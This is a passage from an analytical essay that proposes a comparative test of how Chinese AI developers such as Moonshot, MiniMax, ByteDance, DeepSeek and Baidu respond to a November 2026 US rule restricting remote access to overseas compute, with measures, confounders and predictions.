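The rule on remote access comes fairly close. On 8 November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), the New York Times identified the woman as a former executive of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and reported that US authorities had concluded she was a Chinese intelligence asset. China denies this. Huang resigned, and the Commerce Department filed the rule on 16 November. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) says the rule came in the wake of his resignation.

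The timing helps with this estimate because nothing suggests that Washington picked that week in response to a change in how hard Chinese companies were working. If officials had acted because Moonshot had just sped up, for example, a later slowdown might only be a return to its normal pace.

But the rule was not a complete surprise. The House of Representatives had passed a bill on remote access by 369 votes to 22 in January, and the law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* calls the rule "long-awaited". The controversy probably explains why the rule came in November, but not why Washington wanted one.

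The test would extend the comparison suggested earlier for start-ups to larger firms, separating those that relied heavily on overseas compute from those that didn't. There is little evidence to show which firms belong in which group.

| Firm | What is known about its overseas compute | Place in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for developing Kimi K3 | Exposed |
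| MiniMax | An analyst ranks it among the most vulnerable to the rule | Exposed |
| ByteDance | Seems to have trained its most advanced models mainly in Southeast Asia | Exposed |
| Alibaba | Same as ByteDance, but it also designs its own chips | Exposed |
| DeepSeek | Not among the firms that were training abroad in 2025 | Comparison |
| Baidu | The same analyst considers it well placed because of its data centres in China | Comparison |

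The entry for Moonshot comes from KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), which cites The Information. The entries for MiniMax and Baidu come from Kok and colleagues, those for ByteDance and Alibaba from the Carnegie Endowment, and the one for DeepSeek from ForkLog's *Chinese Tech Giants Shift AI Training Overseas Amid Chip Restrictions*. Tencent is harder to classify because it is leaving some overseas contracts but has large data centres at home, and Z.AI because nobody has published how much compute it rents abroad.

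Company size can't replace this sorting. The rule covers data centres that supply Chinese companies with more compute than about 750 H100s provide, and it appears to count all of a centre's Chinese customers together. A small lab that rents 50 chips in the same data centre as ByteDance could lose access to them too.

The "before" period should end on 31 October 2026, because by 12 November Chinese companies were already asking overseas data centres to reserve capacity and traders in China had begun to stockpile chips. The "after" period should start in March 2027, since data centres that already served Chinese firms have until mid-February to get a licence.

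An observer should also check that the rule reduced the compute available to Chinese firms. Stan's reports of Asian data centres looking for American tenants suggest that it has, and Kok and colleagues mention an analyst who says at least two of Nvidia's server partners have suspended deliveries in Southeast Asia. The benchmark is the Institute for Progress's projection of 2.8 million H100-equivalents abroad by the end of 2027. If Chinese firms have close to that amount despite the rule, either the rule will have failed or Washington will have granted many licences, and the observer will learn little from the test about how firms respond to a shortage.

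Four measures would cover most of what the earlier table of indicators requires:

- Release intervals should count only new models trained from scratch. Z.AI released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, but built it on an existing model with 750 billion parameters while the much larger GLM-5.5 was late. Counting both would hide the delay.
- Domestic chip orders should count only chips for which a company has paid a deposit, to leave out inflated orders. They should also separate chips for training from chips for inference.
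- Hiring should count researchers who develop models separately from chip designers and application engineers.
- Fundraising should record what the money is for as well as how much a company raises. The published accounts of Zhipu and MiniMax will help, but outsiders will have to rely on leaks about Moonshot and DeepSeek.

### What could spoil the test

With only six firms, even the clearest result would have about a 7% probability of arising by luck, more than the 5% that researchers usually accept. If the rule had no effect and each firm's release interval changed for unrelated reasons, there would still be a 1 in 15 chance that DeepSeek and Baidu had the two smallest delays, because there are 15 ways to choose two firms out of six. A steady increase in delays with each firm's reliance on overseas compute would be more convincing. The chance of all six falling in exactly the right order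 by luck is 1 in 720, but someone would need to know the order of reliance in advance.

The exposed firms are also not a random sample. Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers* reports that training abroad increased steadily after Washington blocked the H20 in April 2025. The companies that went abroad may have been those most determined to keep using the best chips. If they also respond unusually vigorously to the new rule, we can't assume that a typical Chinese developer would do the same.

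The two groups will compete for the same domestic chips. A chip that Moonshot gains at DeepSeek's expense would count twice in the comparison, once as a gain and once as a loss, without adding to China's total. Recording each company's orders and deliveries separately would help, since orders are better evidence of what the company wants.

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's tighter defences against distillation are also slowing Chinese developers. Moonshot has reportedly begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead (Constantin, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, 2026). If the exposed firms depended more on distillation than DeepSeek and Baidu did, the test would count delays caused by these defences as effects of the chip rule.

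The best remedy would be to compare a firm that used a lot of overseas compute but little distillation with one that did the opposite. If only the first is delayed, the rule is the more likely cause.

Nvidia's decision to stop shipping the H200 to China could make the effect of the rule look too small. Beijing had allowed DeepSeek, the main comparison firm, to buy some H200s in July, so DeepSeek may have lost a source of chips in the same month as the exposed firms. The error is probably modest, because few H200s had reached the mainland.

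The rush for capacity in early November could delay the effects. A company that reserved a year of compute abroad might continue as normal for part of 2027. But Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that everyone has less advanced compute "no matter when you actually started leasing or building capacities outside of China". If he is right, the late reservations won't have protected anyone for long, though chips that traders stockpiled inside China still could.

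Washington may also change the rule during the test. The bureau will accept comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the compute threshold. A looser threshold would weaken the test in 2027, but we could also see whether the exposed firms rushed to rent abroad again.

### Predictions for 2027 and 2028

The table shows how the exposed firms should differ from the comparison firms under each response. The dates are judgments based on the firms' forecasts and on expected growth in Chinese chip production.

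| Measure | Discouragement | Escalation | Supply constraint | Redirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release intervals | Longer in 2027 and still longer at the end of 2028, even with enough chips | Longer in early 2027, then at or below the old level by the end of 2028 | Longer in 2027, then shorter as soon as chips arrive | Longer in both years for large models, with more frequent releases of other products |
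| Domestic chip orders | Replace less than half of the lost compute by the end of 2027 | Exceed the lost compute by mid-2028 | Roughly match the lost compute by the end of 2027 | Rise mainly for inference, or for chips of the firm's own design |
| Hiring | Fewer model researchers by the end of 2027, with no growth elsewhere | More model researchers by mid-2027 | About the same number of model researchers throughout | Fewer model researchers and more chip or application engineers by the end of 2027 |
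| Fundraising | Little new money for training in 2027, although investors are willing | Larger sums for training by the end of 2027 | About as much as before, partly unspent until 2028 | New money mostly for chips or applications |

Release intervals will provide the earliest evidence. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but people familiar with the company told Reuters that the gap could grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Kimi K4 would appear around January 2027 at the old pace and around mid-2027 at the slower one. A January release would suggest that Moonshot had lost less compute than it feared, or had nearly finished training before the rule. If the model came out in July, that would confirm the delay but be consistent with all four responses.

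Hiring should show whether firms are giving up or racing harder sooner than chip orders will. If, at the end of 2027, the firms exposed to the controls are still replacing model researchers who leave and raising money for training, that would be strong evidence that the controls haven't discouraged them. So would a larger training run within six months of getting enough chips. Survival alone wouldn't be, because a discouraged firm could stay in business for years with its existing models.

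Escalation would look unlikely if the exposed firms' research teams and training funds had grown no faster than those of DeepSeek and Baidu by the end of 2027. But this would only rule out a response specific to firms that lost compute. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) cites experts who expect the rule to give Beijing more reason to develop its own chips, and comparing firms can't measure that kind of national response.

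Evidence against a supply constraint probably won't be available until 2028, when Alibaba and Tencent expect chips to be easier to get or cheaper. If suitable training chips are on sale at normal prices for six months and exposed firms with enough money don't buy them, a shortage will no longer be a good explanation. If supply stays tight through 2028, this will remain untested.

Redirection requires a firm to expand other work as it cuts model research. If an exposed firm cut its model research in 2027 but didn't hire chip designers or application engineers, or spend more on chip design or applications, that would be evidence against redirection. It would also be evidence against redirection if a firm moved its engineers to applications in 2027 and sent them all back to training large models as soon as chips arrived, because that would suggest it was only waiting for chips.

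A firm's response may also change during the test. Moonshot could spend 2027 looking for chips, lose its investors' confidence when it fails to find any, and give up in 2028. An observer who looked only at the end of 2028 would see discouragement and miss the shortage that caused it, so the measures need to be recorded every quarter.
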